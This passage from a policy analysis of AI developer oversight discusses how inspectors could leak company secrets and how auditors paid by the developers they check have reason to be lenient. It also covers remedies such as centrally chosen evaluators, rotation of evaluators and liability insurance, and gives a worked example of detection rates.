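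Secrecy is a more serious problem, because inspectors who can read everything can also leak it. The proposed superintelligence agreement lists the loss of sensitive information among its drawbacks. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, since employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat. That may be true of a determined government, but stealing secrets takes time and may yield only part of them, whereas inspectors would have continuous access to nearly all of them. The additional loss from inspections may be small, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

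A domestic regulator has an easier task, because its inspectors don't work for a rival state and it can prosecute them for leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. Such limits may be necessary, but they can reduce audit accuracy. If the company decides what is too sensitive to show, it will be tempted to withhold whatever would reveal a violation.

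### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Under the FRONTIER Act and similar plans, developers would typically select and pay their own auditors. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this gives auditors a financial reason to be lenient, since strict auditors may lose clients to lenient competitors. Several states have considered this approach. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

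Suppose auditors find 80% of violations but report only half of those because they want their contract renewed. Each audit then has a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and the random audit rate needed for a 20% detection probability doubles from 25% to 50%. If the auditors examine every run, the detection probability is 40%, twice the target. Auditing every run can therefore make up for some leniency, but not for auditors who never report anything serious.

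The Gujarat trial of randomly assigned, centrally paid auditors supports the objection. The rules for AI Act evaluations also take the choice of auditor away from the company. The Commission chooses the experts and considers any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which already works inside Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a separate body that audits the auditors.

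Evaluators who stay for years may come to depend on the goodwill of the people they check. The European Commission has put rotation of individual evaluators on the agenda for its January workshop. New evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, but rotation would also stop a developer from learning what one team tends to overlook.

The Institute for Law & AI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk losing money when they misjudge a developer. This resembles Bova and colleagues' proposal to pay auditors unless they miss a violation, and it has the same limitation. An insurer loses money only if a harm comes to light, somebody traces it to the developer, and the policy covers it. It would therefore have much more reason to check for a fault that might leak customers' data next year than for a false safety report that may never lead to a claim.
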